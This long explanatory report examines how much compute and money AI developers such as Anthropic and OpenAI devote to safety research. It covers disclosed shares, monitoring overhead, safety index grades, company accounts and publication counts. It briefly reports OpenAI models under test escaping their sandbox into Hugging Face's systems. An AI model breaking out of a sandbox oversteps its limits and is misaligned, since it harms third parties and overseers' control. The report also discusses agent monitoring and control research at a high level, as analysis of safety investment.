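It is unknown whether alignment research has since received the promised total. The four years run until July 2027, and the amount is now small for OpenAI. All the chips it was using at the end of 2025 could together supply the total under reading B in about two days, and under reading A in a little over a week. OpenAI may already have given its current alignment team that much compute, but too late to help the researchers whose requests it turned down in 2023 and 2024.

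## What developers have disclosed about their compute

Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes.

Anthropic released the estimate on September 17, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. The company measured how much of its AI R&D is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction), and how it allocates compute. Wheatley reports that it also described its methods so that other developers could make the same measurements. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down, so the 6% describes its choices without such an agreement.

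### How Anthropic counted safety work

The Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes the method in detail in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). According to the article, Anthropic considers its estimate conservative because it did not count mixed-purpose work as safety research and left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers.

Excluding mixed-purpose work could greatly lower the share. If 6.4% of the remaining R&D compute went to work that also improved safety, counting it would double the share to 12%. If most of Anthropic's research is mixed, counting all of it could raise the share above 50%. That figure would be a poor guide to the company's priorities, since it would include a lot of work that Anthropic would have done anyway to improve its products.

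Anthropic also classified its own work, and researchers can't always tell in advance whether a safety project will make models more useful. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback is an alignment method that also made chatbots much better products.

Leaving out the classifiers changes the meaning of the 6% less, because screening customers' requests is part of serving customers, not R&D. If classifiers used, say, 4 units of compute for every 100 used by R&D, the combined share would be 9.6% (10/104).

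If R&D took half of Anthropic's compute that week, safety research took about 3% of the total. By Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, 3% would be about 36,000 H100s. The compute OpenAI pledged in 2023 was probably closer to 10,000 H100s, not counting chips on order. Anthropic's safety researchers may therefore have had more than three times as much compute as OpenAI promised, even though it was a much smaller percentage of their company's total.

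### What one week of compute can show

A single week can't show whether Anthropic's safety share is rising or falling, and it may not be typical. Suppose safety research always uses 6 units of compute and R&D as a whole normally uses 100, so the safety share is 6%. If a training run finishes and Anthropic uses its 20 units to serve customers, the share rises to 7.5%. If Anthropic instead starts another 20-unit run on new chips, the share falls to 5%.

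Anthropic also chose which week's figures to publish. Nothing suggests it picked a flattering week, but regular reports would remove that doubt. Dean and Larsen suggest companies could publish their compute allocation every two weeks.

According to IT之家, Anthropic also cautions that compute is an incomplete measure of its safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. For example, if each safety researcher used half as much compute as a colleague in capability research, a 6% share of compute would correspond to about 11% of the researchers. If each used a quarter as much, it would correspond to about 20%.

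However, final training runs probably explain only a little of the gap. If they used the same share of Anthropic's R&D compute that week as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024, removing them from the total would raise the safety share from 6% to 6.6%, or to 7.8% with MiniMax's higher figure. Anthropic's argument therefore depends mostly on safety experiments being smaller than capability experiments. This is plausible because developers often need to test new training methods at large scale.

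A safety team's share of compute can also be low because the company gives it less than it needs. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a small share and was asking for more. To tell whether Anthropic's safety researchers had enough, outsiders would need to know how much compute they requested and how often the company turned them down.

### The disputed 12% figure

Anthropic also published a figure of about 12% for the same week, and press accounts disagree about what it measures. IT之家 describes it as safety research's share of the compute used for AI-driven R&D, which is R&D that AI systems carry out. EconoTimes describes it as AI-driven R&D's share of all R&D compute, which would not be a measure of safety research.

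If IT之家 is right, AI-driven R&D used at most about half of Anthropic's R&D compute. At half, the 12% of AI-driven compute that went to safety would equal 6% of all R&D compute, which is safety's entire share. If AI-driven R&D used a quarter, or 25 of every 100 units, safety research would have used 3 of those 25 units and 3 of the other 75. Half of safety compute would then have been AI-driven, compared with about 23% of the compute for everything else, so safety researchers would have been handing more of their work to AI than their colleagues were.

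If EconoTimes is right, AI-driven R&D used 12% of R&D compute. We don't know how much of that was for safety, but it could have been anywhere from none to half.

Some evidence supports each account. IT之家 published its report within hours of Anthropic's post and describes the method in more detail. It applies the warning about mixed-purpose work to the compute percentages in general, which makes more sense if both are shares of compute used for safety. EconoTimes published a much shorter article five weeks later, but it reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents. A company considering such a limit would want to know how much compute those agents were already using.

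Anthropic has also measured how much AI contributes to its research, but this does not establish how much of its compute goes to safety research. The company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Its AI model, Claude, then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader rated how automated they were.

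Anthropic concluded that Claude was leading about 26% of its AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work but was not doing any of the measured work fully autonomously.

These percentages measure shares of work, which can differ greatly from shares of compute. Fixing a small bug and launching a large training run might each count as one task, but the training run uses far more chips. Claude could therefore have led 26% of the work while AI-driven R&D used 12% of the compute, the share EconoTimes' account would suggest. The 26% is also compatible with IT之家's account.

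Under either account, about 6% of Anthropic's total R&D compute that week went to safety, so it would be wrong to quote 12% as the company's safety share. It is worth checking Anthropic's own wording before relying on the 12% figure.

### Outside checks on Anthropic's figures

Anthropic produced these figures itself. In its September post, it said it planned to bring in outside evaluators from several organizations and give them access similar to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor key metrics such as those it had just published. IT之家 reports that Anthropic regards the metrics as prototypes, and that comparing developers would require common methods and independent verification.

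A later outside assessment shows how hard it can be to make this kind of checking public. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That is a different question from how much compute goes to safety, so the assessment should not be taken as confirming the 6%.

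Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this was confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

An audit of the safety share might face the same problem. Anthropic has already published the percentage, so it would have little reason to object to an auditor confirming it. But the auditor would need records of individual experiments, which could reveal what Anthropic is working on. Outsiders might then have to trust the auditor's judgment of how Anthropic classified its projects, without seeing the projects themselves.

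### OpenAI's 20% monitoring cost

According to Constantin, OpenAI said in August 2026 that a new monitoring system it was running on its riskiest work added about 20% to that work's compute cost. The company said it would not bill customers for the increase.

OpenAI had introduced the system after two events. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills got out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On August 7, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework.

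OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them for weaknesses. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards with smaller training jobs and evaluations.

The 20% figure compares the compute used for monitoring with the compute used by the monitored work, so it is not the share of OpenAI's compute that goes to safety. For every 100 units the work uses, monitoring adds 20, which is 16.7% of the combined 120. Monitoring's share of all OpenAI's compute depends on how much work the system covers. If the covered work would otherwise use 5% of the company's compute, monitoring makes up about 1% of the new total, rising to about 9% if the work would otherwise use half.

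OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 6% measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI gives safety three times as much. OpenAI's figure applies only to the work its system monitors, and the system would have to cover almost a third of the company's computing work before monitoring used 6% of its compute. Even then, the 6% would be the share of all OpenAI's compute that goes to safeguards, whereas Anthropic's figure is the share of its R&D compute that goes to safety research.

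The figure also cannot be compared with the 2023 pledge, which was for research. The compute needed for ongoing monitoring rises and falls with the amount of work monitored, so OpenAI could use a great deal of compute for monitoring without giving alignment researchers any more chips for their experiments.

Higher monitoring overhead doesn't necessarily mean better protection, either. If OpenAI found a way to catch the same dangerous actions with half the compute, the overhead would fall from 20% to 10% with no loss of safety. To judge whether the system is worth the overhead, outsiders would also need to know which dangerous actions it catches and misses.

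Anthropic has published some information of this kind about its monitoring. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026 and found that its real-time system had blocked about one action in every 47,000. That is more than 20,000 blocked actions in the month. Another system reviews agents' actions afterward, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and sends the roughly 50 most urgent to human reviewers.

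These counts don't show how many dangerous actions Anthropic's systems missed, or how many of the blocked actions were harmless. Combining them with OpenAI's 20% wouldn't show how much compute it takes to stop a dangerous action, because the two companies run different systems on different work.

Counting monitoring as safety research could also distort a company's safety share. Suppose AI-driven R&D uses 12 of every 100 units of R&D compute, and monitoring it takes an additional 20% of that amount. Monitoring would then use 2.4 units, equal to 40% of Anthropic's entire safety figure. Monitoring is likely to use more compute as companies hand more of their research to AI agents, so a safety share that included it could rise even if safety researchers got no additional compute.

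### Safety resources in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares more developers, but it grades their safety practices and does not calculate a safety share. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas.

None of the 37 indicators is specifically about the compute, money or staff that a company gives to safety. The closest are the four in an area called Existential Safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival. They cover a company's strategy, its internal monitoring and controls, its technical safety research, and its support for safety research outside the company. The institute also sent companies a survey that included nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Five of the nine companies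 responded.

| Company | Overall grade | Existential Safety grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

Existential Safety was the weakest area across the industry. The low grades suggest the experts thought companies were doing far too little, but they don't show how much of the problem was a lack of resources. A company could fund a large research team and still get a poor grade because it had no convincing strategy. Its grade could also fall for reasons unrelated to research budgets. For example, reviewers criticized several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, for weakening earlier promises to pause development if their models became too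 dangerous.

The index comes closest to a finding about resources in its comments on xAI, which Epoch AI lists as SpaceXAI. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team and urged it to build a substantial one. But xAI did not answer the survey, so the institute relied on public information and might have missed safety staff whose work xAI had not published.

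The comments on two Chinese companies show why it would be hard to calculate every developer's safety share in the same way. The institute credits Z.ai with some safety research built into its products, which Anthropic's method might exclude as mixed-purpose work. At Alibaba Cloud, the team that builds the Qwen models splits responsibility for safety with Alibaba's security team, so an estimate covering only the Qwen team could miss some of the company's safety work.

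The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so its grades don't reflect OpenAI's August figure or Anthropic's September figures. Anthropic's first place in the index and its decision to publish a safety share are signs of relative openness, but they don't show that it gives a larger share of its compute to safety than its competitors do.

### How the disclosures compare

The table gives the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, including both accounts of Anthropic's 12%. Developers not listed may also have disclosed something about their compute.

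| Company and figure | Period | Numerator | Denominator | Who measured it | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, about 6% | July 13–20, 2026 | Compute for safety research, excluding mixed-purpose work and safety classifiers | All AI R&D compute | Anthropic | No outside check reported; Anthropic planned to have outside evaluators monitor such metrics |
| Anthropic, about 12%, according to IT之家 | July 13–20, 2026 | Compute for safety research within AI-driven R&D | Compute for AI-driven R&D | Anthropic | Same as above |
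| Anthropic, about 12%, according to EconoTimes | July 13–20, 2026 | Compute for AI-driven R&D, whether or not it concerns safety | All AI R&D compute | Anthropic | Same as above |
| OpenAI, about 20% | Announced in August 2026 | Extra compute for monitoring | Compute cost of the monitored work, before monitoring | OpenAI | No outside check reported |

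## What company accounts show about safety budgets

Converting a safety share into dollars requires knowing what the company spends, but developers' accounts divide spending only into broad categories. Epoch AI's breakdown covers three developers. The percentages below are shares of each company's total expenses.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
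| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Inference compute | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion (30%), including other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | Included with staff | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |

R&D compute was the largest category at all three companies, and none of the categories separates out safety research.

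The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their share-listing documents but still have problems. Denain and Wu point out that Z.ai's R&D compute figure covers only fees to outside providers, not hardware the company owns. They also give MiniMax's R&D compute as $141 million over four quarters, almost the same as Epoch AI's table gives for three of those quarters. The two totals must either cover different costs or include a mistake about the period.

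Anthropic's figures are less certain because Epoch AI worked them out from press reports. In December 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion that year, before interest, taxes and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. That implies expenses of $9.7 billion. The Information also reported a gross margin of 40%, so Epoch AI assumed that the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, paid for inference.

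Anthropic's later disclosures are consistent with this estimate. According to the research firm Sacra, the company spent $4.381 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, which would leave about $2.4 billion of Epoch AI's $6.8 billion total for the last quarter. That is plausible for a company growing this quickly, since Sacra's ratios of revenue to compute imply that Anthropic spent about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

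According to You's estimates, compute spending is growing fourfold each year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If a safety team's budget doubled every year, its share of Anthropic's compute spending would therefore halve each year.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have reported

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. The filing lists $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Downing estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that most of that went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers.

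Anthropic's total R&D expense for the same six months was $9.74 billion, according to R&D World. This is more than its whole compute bill, so at least $800 million of the R&D expense went to staff and other costs. If 70% of the compute bill was for R&D, about $3.5 billion of the R&D expense went to staff and other costs.

Those costs could make safety's share of R&D spending quite different from its share of R&D compute. Suppose safety research received 6% of that R&D compute, and each safety researcher used half as much compute as a researcher in other areas. About 11% of the researchers would then have worked on safety. If the $3.5 billion was split in proportion to the number of researchers, safety would have received about $760 million including compute, or 7.8% of R&D spending.

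None of the expense figures that journalists and analysts have reported from Anthropic's filing is for safety research. If Anthropic gives a separate figure, it should be in the filing's expense notes.

The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law requires such a company to report to stockholders on its public purpose at least every two years. The board can choose how to measure progress, so Anthropic could meet that requirement without publishing a safety budget.

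Anthropic also warns investors that AI may soon speed up the company's research enough to meet a threshold in its safety policy, which could trigger extra safety rules (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Those rules might be expensive, but the warning is about a future risk and doesn't show what Anthropic spends on safety now.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company to investors and is playing down both the danger from AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the lack of a prominent safety budget in the filing would be only weak evidence that the budget is small.

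OpenAI has not yet gone public. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI*, a newsletter post about Anthropic's filing, that people now expected OpenAI to list in 2027. But OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 reached the press through the writer Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarizes the main figures, including revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. These figures don't show what the computing was used for, so they can't be used to calculate a safety share either.

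### What the accounting rules require

US accounting rules require companies to disclose their total R&D expense for each period, but not to break it down by purpose. International standards, which many companies listed in Hong Kong use, are similar. A developer can follow either set of rules without revealing whether it spent 1% or 30% of its research budget on safety.

A US-listed company might have to reveal more in some situations, but it wouldn't have to publish a full safety budget. It must report significant expenses within each business segment if the executive who allocates resources regularly receives those figures as part of the segment's results. It must also tell investors about trends that are likely to have a material effect on its finances. For example, if new safety requirements were about to delay an important model, the company might have to discuss the expected effect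 on revenue.

Another US rule, due to take effect for fiscal years beginning in 2027, will require public companies to show how much of each main expense category is employee pay. That should reveal Anthropic's staff costs, but safety researchers' pay would still be combined with other researchers' pay.

Some machine-written wikis give precise percentages for developers' safety budgets, but those numbers don't come from any company figure and shouldn't be used as evidence.

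### Estimating Anthropic's safety compute in dollars

Anthropic's published accounts and its 6% estimate together allow a rough calculation of what it spends on safety compute. Sacra puts the company's compute and infrastructure expense for the third quarter of 2026 at $9.863 billion. The calculation needs two main assumptions:

- R&D used half of this spending.
- Safety research's 6% share of R&D compute, which Anthropic measured for one week in July, held for the whole quarter.

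Half of $9.863 billion is about $4.93 billion, and 6% of that is about $296 million. The table shows how the result changes with the first assumption.

| R&D's assumed part of compute spending | R&D compute | Safety compute at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $2.96 billion | About $180 million |
| 50% | $4.93 billion | About $300 million |
| 70% | $6.90 billion | About $410 million |

Evidence from earlier periods favors the upper half of this range. Epoch AI's figures imply that R&D made up 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, and Downing reports that it made up most of that spending in the first half of 2026. If R&D's share was also 60% in the quarter, safety compute would be about $355 million.

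However, the third quarter may have been unusual. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. If Anthropic used all of that compute to serve customers, R&D could have accounted for at most 49% of the quarter's spending. There is no public breakdown of who used it, so 50% is a reasonable middle case.

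The estimate also depends on the second assumption. In the middle case, each percentage point of safety share adds about $49 million, so a quarterly average of 4% would give about $200 million and an average of 8% about $395 million.

The calculation also equates a share of compute with a share of dollars. This would overstate safety spending if safety researchers mostly used older or cheaper chips, as a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team said that team did. It would understate safety spending if they relied on the expensive short-term compute. The expense category also includes infrastructure, some of which may not have supported research.

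On the middle estimate, Anthropic spent $300 million on safety compute in one quarter, which was 3% of its compute and infrastructure expense and 1.7% of its $17.5 billion in operating costs. Neither percentage includes safety researchers' pay, and both exclude mixed-purpose work and safety classifiers, as Anthropic does. The $300 million is more than two-thirds of what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023, but the size of the sum does not by itself show that it is enough for safety research.

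### Money for outside research

Developers also pay for safety research at universities and nonprofits. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million from the companies and several philanthropists. Two months later OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman AI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, contributed part of the money.

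In 2026, OpenAI granted $7.5 million for independent alignment research. Anthropic has committed $10 million to Canadian AI research, some of which may be unrelated to safety (Anthropic, 2026).

The next table compares each pledge with a developer's compute spending. For OpenAI's 2023 grants, it uses the company's spending in 2024, when most of the grants were due to go out.

| Pledge | Amount | Compute spending for comparison | Pledge as a share of that spending |
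|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, 2023 | More than $10 million | Anthropic, 2023: $433 million | At least 2.3%, if Anthropic had paid for all of it |
| OpenAI grants, announced in December 2023 | $10 million | OpenAI, 2024: $6.8 billion | 0.15% |
| OpenAI grant for independent alignment research, 2026 | $7.5 million | OpenAI, 2026: about $50 billion committed | 0.015% |
| Anthropic's commitment to Canadian AI research, 2026 | $10 million | Anthropic, January–September 2026: $18.8 billion | 0.05% |

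The first percentage greatly overstates Anthropic's contribution because several companies and philanthropists shared the cost. OpenAI's 2024 figure includes both R&D and inference compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. At that rate, it would spend $7.5 million in about 80 minutes.

The four pledges total about $37.5 million, roughly an eighth of the middle estimate for Anthropic's internal safety compute in a single quarter. The pledges wouldn't pay for many experiments at the scale of a frontier developer.

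These amounts are also pledges, and may not all have been paid. Funders often pay grants in installments and may spend part of a fund on administration. They would need to publish their yearly payments to show how much researchers received.

The largest pledge came in October 2025, when the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health, including cures for diseases, and to "AI resilience," meaning technical ways to reduce harm from AI. At the time, it set no deadline and did not divide the money between the two areas. The total is almost three-quarters of OpenAI's reported costs for 2025, but counting it as that year's safety budget would include medical research and money the foundation may not spend for many years.

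Anthropic has also made large charitable commitments, including the pledge of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Rijo reports that the company recorded $2.0 billion in charges for its donation matching program in the third quarter of 2026. That is nearly seven times the middle estimate for its safety compute, and some of the money may eventually reach safety researchers. But donors to a matching program usually choose the charities, which need not work on AI. The charges were also non-cash, so Anthropic did not pay out $2.0 billion that quarter.

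## What counts of published research show

Developers' accounts don't list safety research separately, but anyone can read what developers publish. Researchers can count a company's papers and blog posts, sort them by topic and track the results over several years without the company's help. They can also apply the same method to several companies, whereas Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its R&D compute covers one company for one week.

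Counts of published research include only what companies chose to release, and they usually give a short blog post the same weight as a project that took a large team a year.

### Safety's share of company publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) applies this method to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It uses 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. It leaves out other developers partly because they don't list their research as conveniently.

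The analysis used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate, from each title, the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. It then rounded the safety probability, so each item counted as either entirely about safety or not about safety at all. It also fitted a curve for each company to show how safety's share of its publications changed over time.

Safety's share of published research rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and clearly fell at Anthropic. These trends surprised the author, who had started from the AI safety community's general belief that Anthropic gives the most resources to safety, with OpenAI and DeepMind level behind it. The author concluded that OpenAI deserved more credit than it got and that Anthropic's reputation came mostly from around 2023. Someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their current output might rank them equally.

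The data are thin for such conclusions. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so reclassifying one post would change the share for a typical year by about 17 percentage points. For Anthropic, with about 17 posts a year, the change would be about 6 points. Fitting a curve smooths out these jumps but adds no information.

Rounding also loses information. If the model gave each of ten posts a 40% chance of being about safety, we would expect about four safety posts, but the study would count none. Mixed-purpose work is especially likely to get a middling probability when the model classifies it from the title alone.

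Safety's share of Anthropic's posts could have fallen for at least two reasons other than a drop in safety research. The author suggests that the teams behind products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, may have started publishing more. Safety posts may also have increased, but more slowly than other posts. If Anthropic had gone from 10 safety posts out of 12 to 20 out of 40, safety's share would have dropped from 83% to 50% while the number of safety posts doubled.

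The count also seems to leave out many of Anthropic's safety posts. A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research on a separate blog, and listed 15 items that appeared only there. If half of the 86 posts in the study were about safety, adding those 15 would raise the share from 50% to 57%. The share would change more for the most recent years, because many of the missing posts date from 2025. The author agreed that a new version should include them.

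Comparisons with DeepMind are even harder because its index lists research papers, while the other two lists contain posts that a company chose to put on its website. The author considers DeepMind's share a better guide to how its researchers spend their time, and warns against giving much weight to the difference between DeepMind and the others.

### Which kinds of safety research companies publish

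An older review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, looked more closely at safety papers from the same three companies. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) included papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that a company had published on its website or whose first author worked there. Each paper also had to be relevant to developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents.

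The researchers searched the companies' websites by hand and used a program to search a preprint server for papers with certain words in the title. They then read titles and abstracts, and more of the paper if they were unsure. They found 80 papers, or fewer than three a month from the three companies combined. In September 2024, they corrected errors in the code that had left some papers out of an earlier version.

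Delaney and colleagues put each paper in the one category that fitted best. They also asked what commercial reasons companies had for each kind of work, considering its effect on reputation, its help with regulation and whether it made products more useful. The table gives their counts and some of the main reasons.

| Category | Papers | Commercial reasons for or against |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Makes products more helpful and less likely to offend |
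| Interpretability: understanding a model's internal workings | 19 | Attracts technical staff and may help satisfy rules on explaining decisions |
| Robustness: keeping models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Lets companies sell AI for higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Regulators increasingly require them |
| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | Could make AI agents less useful |
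| Honest AI | 3 | Makes products more reliable |
| Safety by design: alternatives to current AI methods | 2 | Slow and speculative, with little near-term benefit to products |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | May help with safety and privacy rules |
| Model organisms: building misaligned models in order to study them | 1 | Could alarm the public or increase legal liability |
| Multi-agent safety: risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | Useful for AI agents, but it may be unclear which company is to blame for a failure |
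| Control: limiting the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 | Could allow wider deployment, but implies that the company's models may be misaligned |

The four largest categories contain 69 of the 80 papers (86%), and all four have fairly clear commercial uses. But commercial incentives don't fully explain the counts, since honest AI would make products much more useful and the companies published only three papers on it. Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues thought this might reflect that company's values and history more than incentives that all developers share.

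Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) supports the idea that safety research can pay for itself. It lists the company's safety and interpretability research among the activities that have both public benefit and for-profit value, and gives this as the reason for keeping them inside the company. If that is right, companies would do some safety research even if they cared only about profit, and outside money would be most needed for the research they can't profit from.

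Delaney and colleagues predicted that research on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design might progress slowly without outside support. They expected companies to do somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

The prediction about model organisms looks too pessimistic, at least for OpenAI. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists several OpenAI papers on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave more broadly. Researchers usually study this by deliberately training such models. OpenAI's Superalignment team had planned similar experiments in 2023, so the lack of papers by mid-2024 was weak evidence that the company was unwilling to do this work.

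A company with a count of zero may still have been doing relevant work. DeepMind, for example, had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and had developed Melting Pot, a set of tests that measure how well AI agents cooperate. The review's search missed this work for reasons such as the first author's employer or a title without the right keywords.

The review also can't be used to calculate what share of the companies' papers were about safety, because the researchers didn't count the other papers. The 31 papers on human feedback were 39% of the safety papers they found, not of all the papers the companies published.

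### What companies keep private

Readers of the 2026 study objected that developers often publish safety research but rarely publish research that would help rivals build better frontier models. If so, counting papers would overstate safety's share of the work companies do. The author had expected successful capability research to become public after about six months, but one reader replied that most of it never does.

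The size of this bias depends on how likely a company is to publish each kind of work. Suppose a company completes 1,000 research projects, of which 100 are about safety and 900 about capabilities. Safety's true share is always 10%, but its share of publications varies widely:

| Safety projects published | Capability projects published | Safety's share of publications |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (50 projects) | 5% (45 projects) | 53% |
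| 20% (20 projects) | 5% (45 projects) | 31% |
| 20% (20 projects) | 20% (180 projects) | 10% |
| 10% (10 projects) | 20% (180 projects) | 5% |

A change in secrecy can also look like a change in priorities. If this company went from publishing 20% of its capability projects to 5%, and still published 20% of its safety projects, safety's share of its publications would triple even though the company's research hadn't changed. The rise in safety's share of OpenAI's publications in the 2026 study could partly reflect growing secrecy about capability research.

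There is good evidence that companies withhold capability research. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment because the evidence could help competitors, and that reason applies equally to new training methods.

As of early December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page has no heading for the teams that train Claude, even though developing more capable models takes up much of the company's research compute. The page groups posts under seven headings: alignment, interpretability, frontier red team (which tests the limits of what models can do), societal impacts, economics, engineering and science.

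DeepMind may be different because it publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models. These papers reveal little to competitors, but they lower safety's share of the company's publications. That share could therefore be lower at DeepMind than at OpenAI or Anthropic even if all three companies gave safety the same share of their work on frontier models.

Companies also keep some safety research private. Delaney and colleagues give several possible reasons:

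- A paper on defending models against attacks might help attackers get around the defense.
- A method that makes models both safer and more capable could help competitors or foreign governments.
- Researchers may not want to spend time writing a paper.

These reasons apply more to some fields than others. Interpretability research is relatively safe to publish, while robustness research may be especially likely to stay private. If companies had published 80% of their interpretability projects but only 30% of their robustness projects, the review's 19 interpretability papers would represent about 24 projects, and its 10 robustness papers about 33. Robustness would then have been the larger field, despite having about half as many papers.

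There is less direct evidence of how much safety research companies withhold. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* says its author knows safety researchers at DeepMind who seem to have more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. This is a secondhand report about an unknown number of people, but it suggests that DeepMind may do more safety research than its papers show.

Overall, publication counts probably overstate safety's share of research at Anthropic and OpenAI. These companies compete on capability research, so they have a strong reason to hide it, whereas publishing safety research can improve their reputation and help them hire. For DeepMind, it is hard to say whether the counts overstate or understate safety's share.

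### Comparing publications with compute

Anthropic is the only company whose safety share of publications can be compared with a disclosed share of compute. Its research page lists 232 posts under seven headings, including 50 on alignment and 35 on interpretability, which together make up 37% of the total (85/232). Adding the frontier red team's 39 posts raises the share to 53% (124/232).

The posts on economics and societal impacts are mostly about how AI affects people, so they arguably count as neither safety nor capability research. Leaving out these 58 posts raises safety's share to 71% (124/174). These percentages are approximate because a post by two teams may appear under both headings.

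Safety's share of Anthropic's posts is therefore about 6 to 12 times its 6% share of R&D compute. The figures cover different periods, and Anthropic left mixed-purpose work out of the 6%, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. We would expect a large gap even if both figures were exact, because research projects need very different amounts of compute.

For example, running 1,000 H100 chips for a week at $2 per chip-hour costs about $336,000. Fifty safety papers that each used this much compute would cost about $17 million, or 0.4% of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI reports Anthropic spent on R&D compute in 2025. OpenAI could describe GPT-4.5's final training run in a single post, but Denain and Wu's assumptions put the cost of that run at roughly $400 million, or about 1,200 times the cost of one of these experiments.

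When a developer publishes a larger share of its safety projects than of its capability projects, the gap between safety's share of posts and its share of compute widens. If alignment and interpretability account for 37% of Anthropic's posts but 6% of its R&D compute, Anthropic used about nine times as much compute per post on its other work. A typical capability project might have needed three times as much compute as a safety project and been a third as likely to lead to a post. Or capability projects might have needed nine times as much compute, and Anthropic might have published both kinds equally often. The two shares alone can't show which is closer to the truth.

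The comparison suggests that much of Anthropic's safety compute goes to work that never gets its own post. On the middle estimate, Anthropic spent about $300 million on safety compute in the third quarter of 2026, enough for nearly 900 experiments of the size described above. Its research page has 85 posts from the alignment and interpretability teams from all years. Some published experiments may have been much larger, and a single post can describe many experiments. But failed experiments, unfinished projects and private research probably account for some of the difference.

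## How safety compute can be defined and audited

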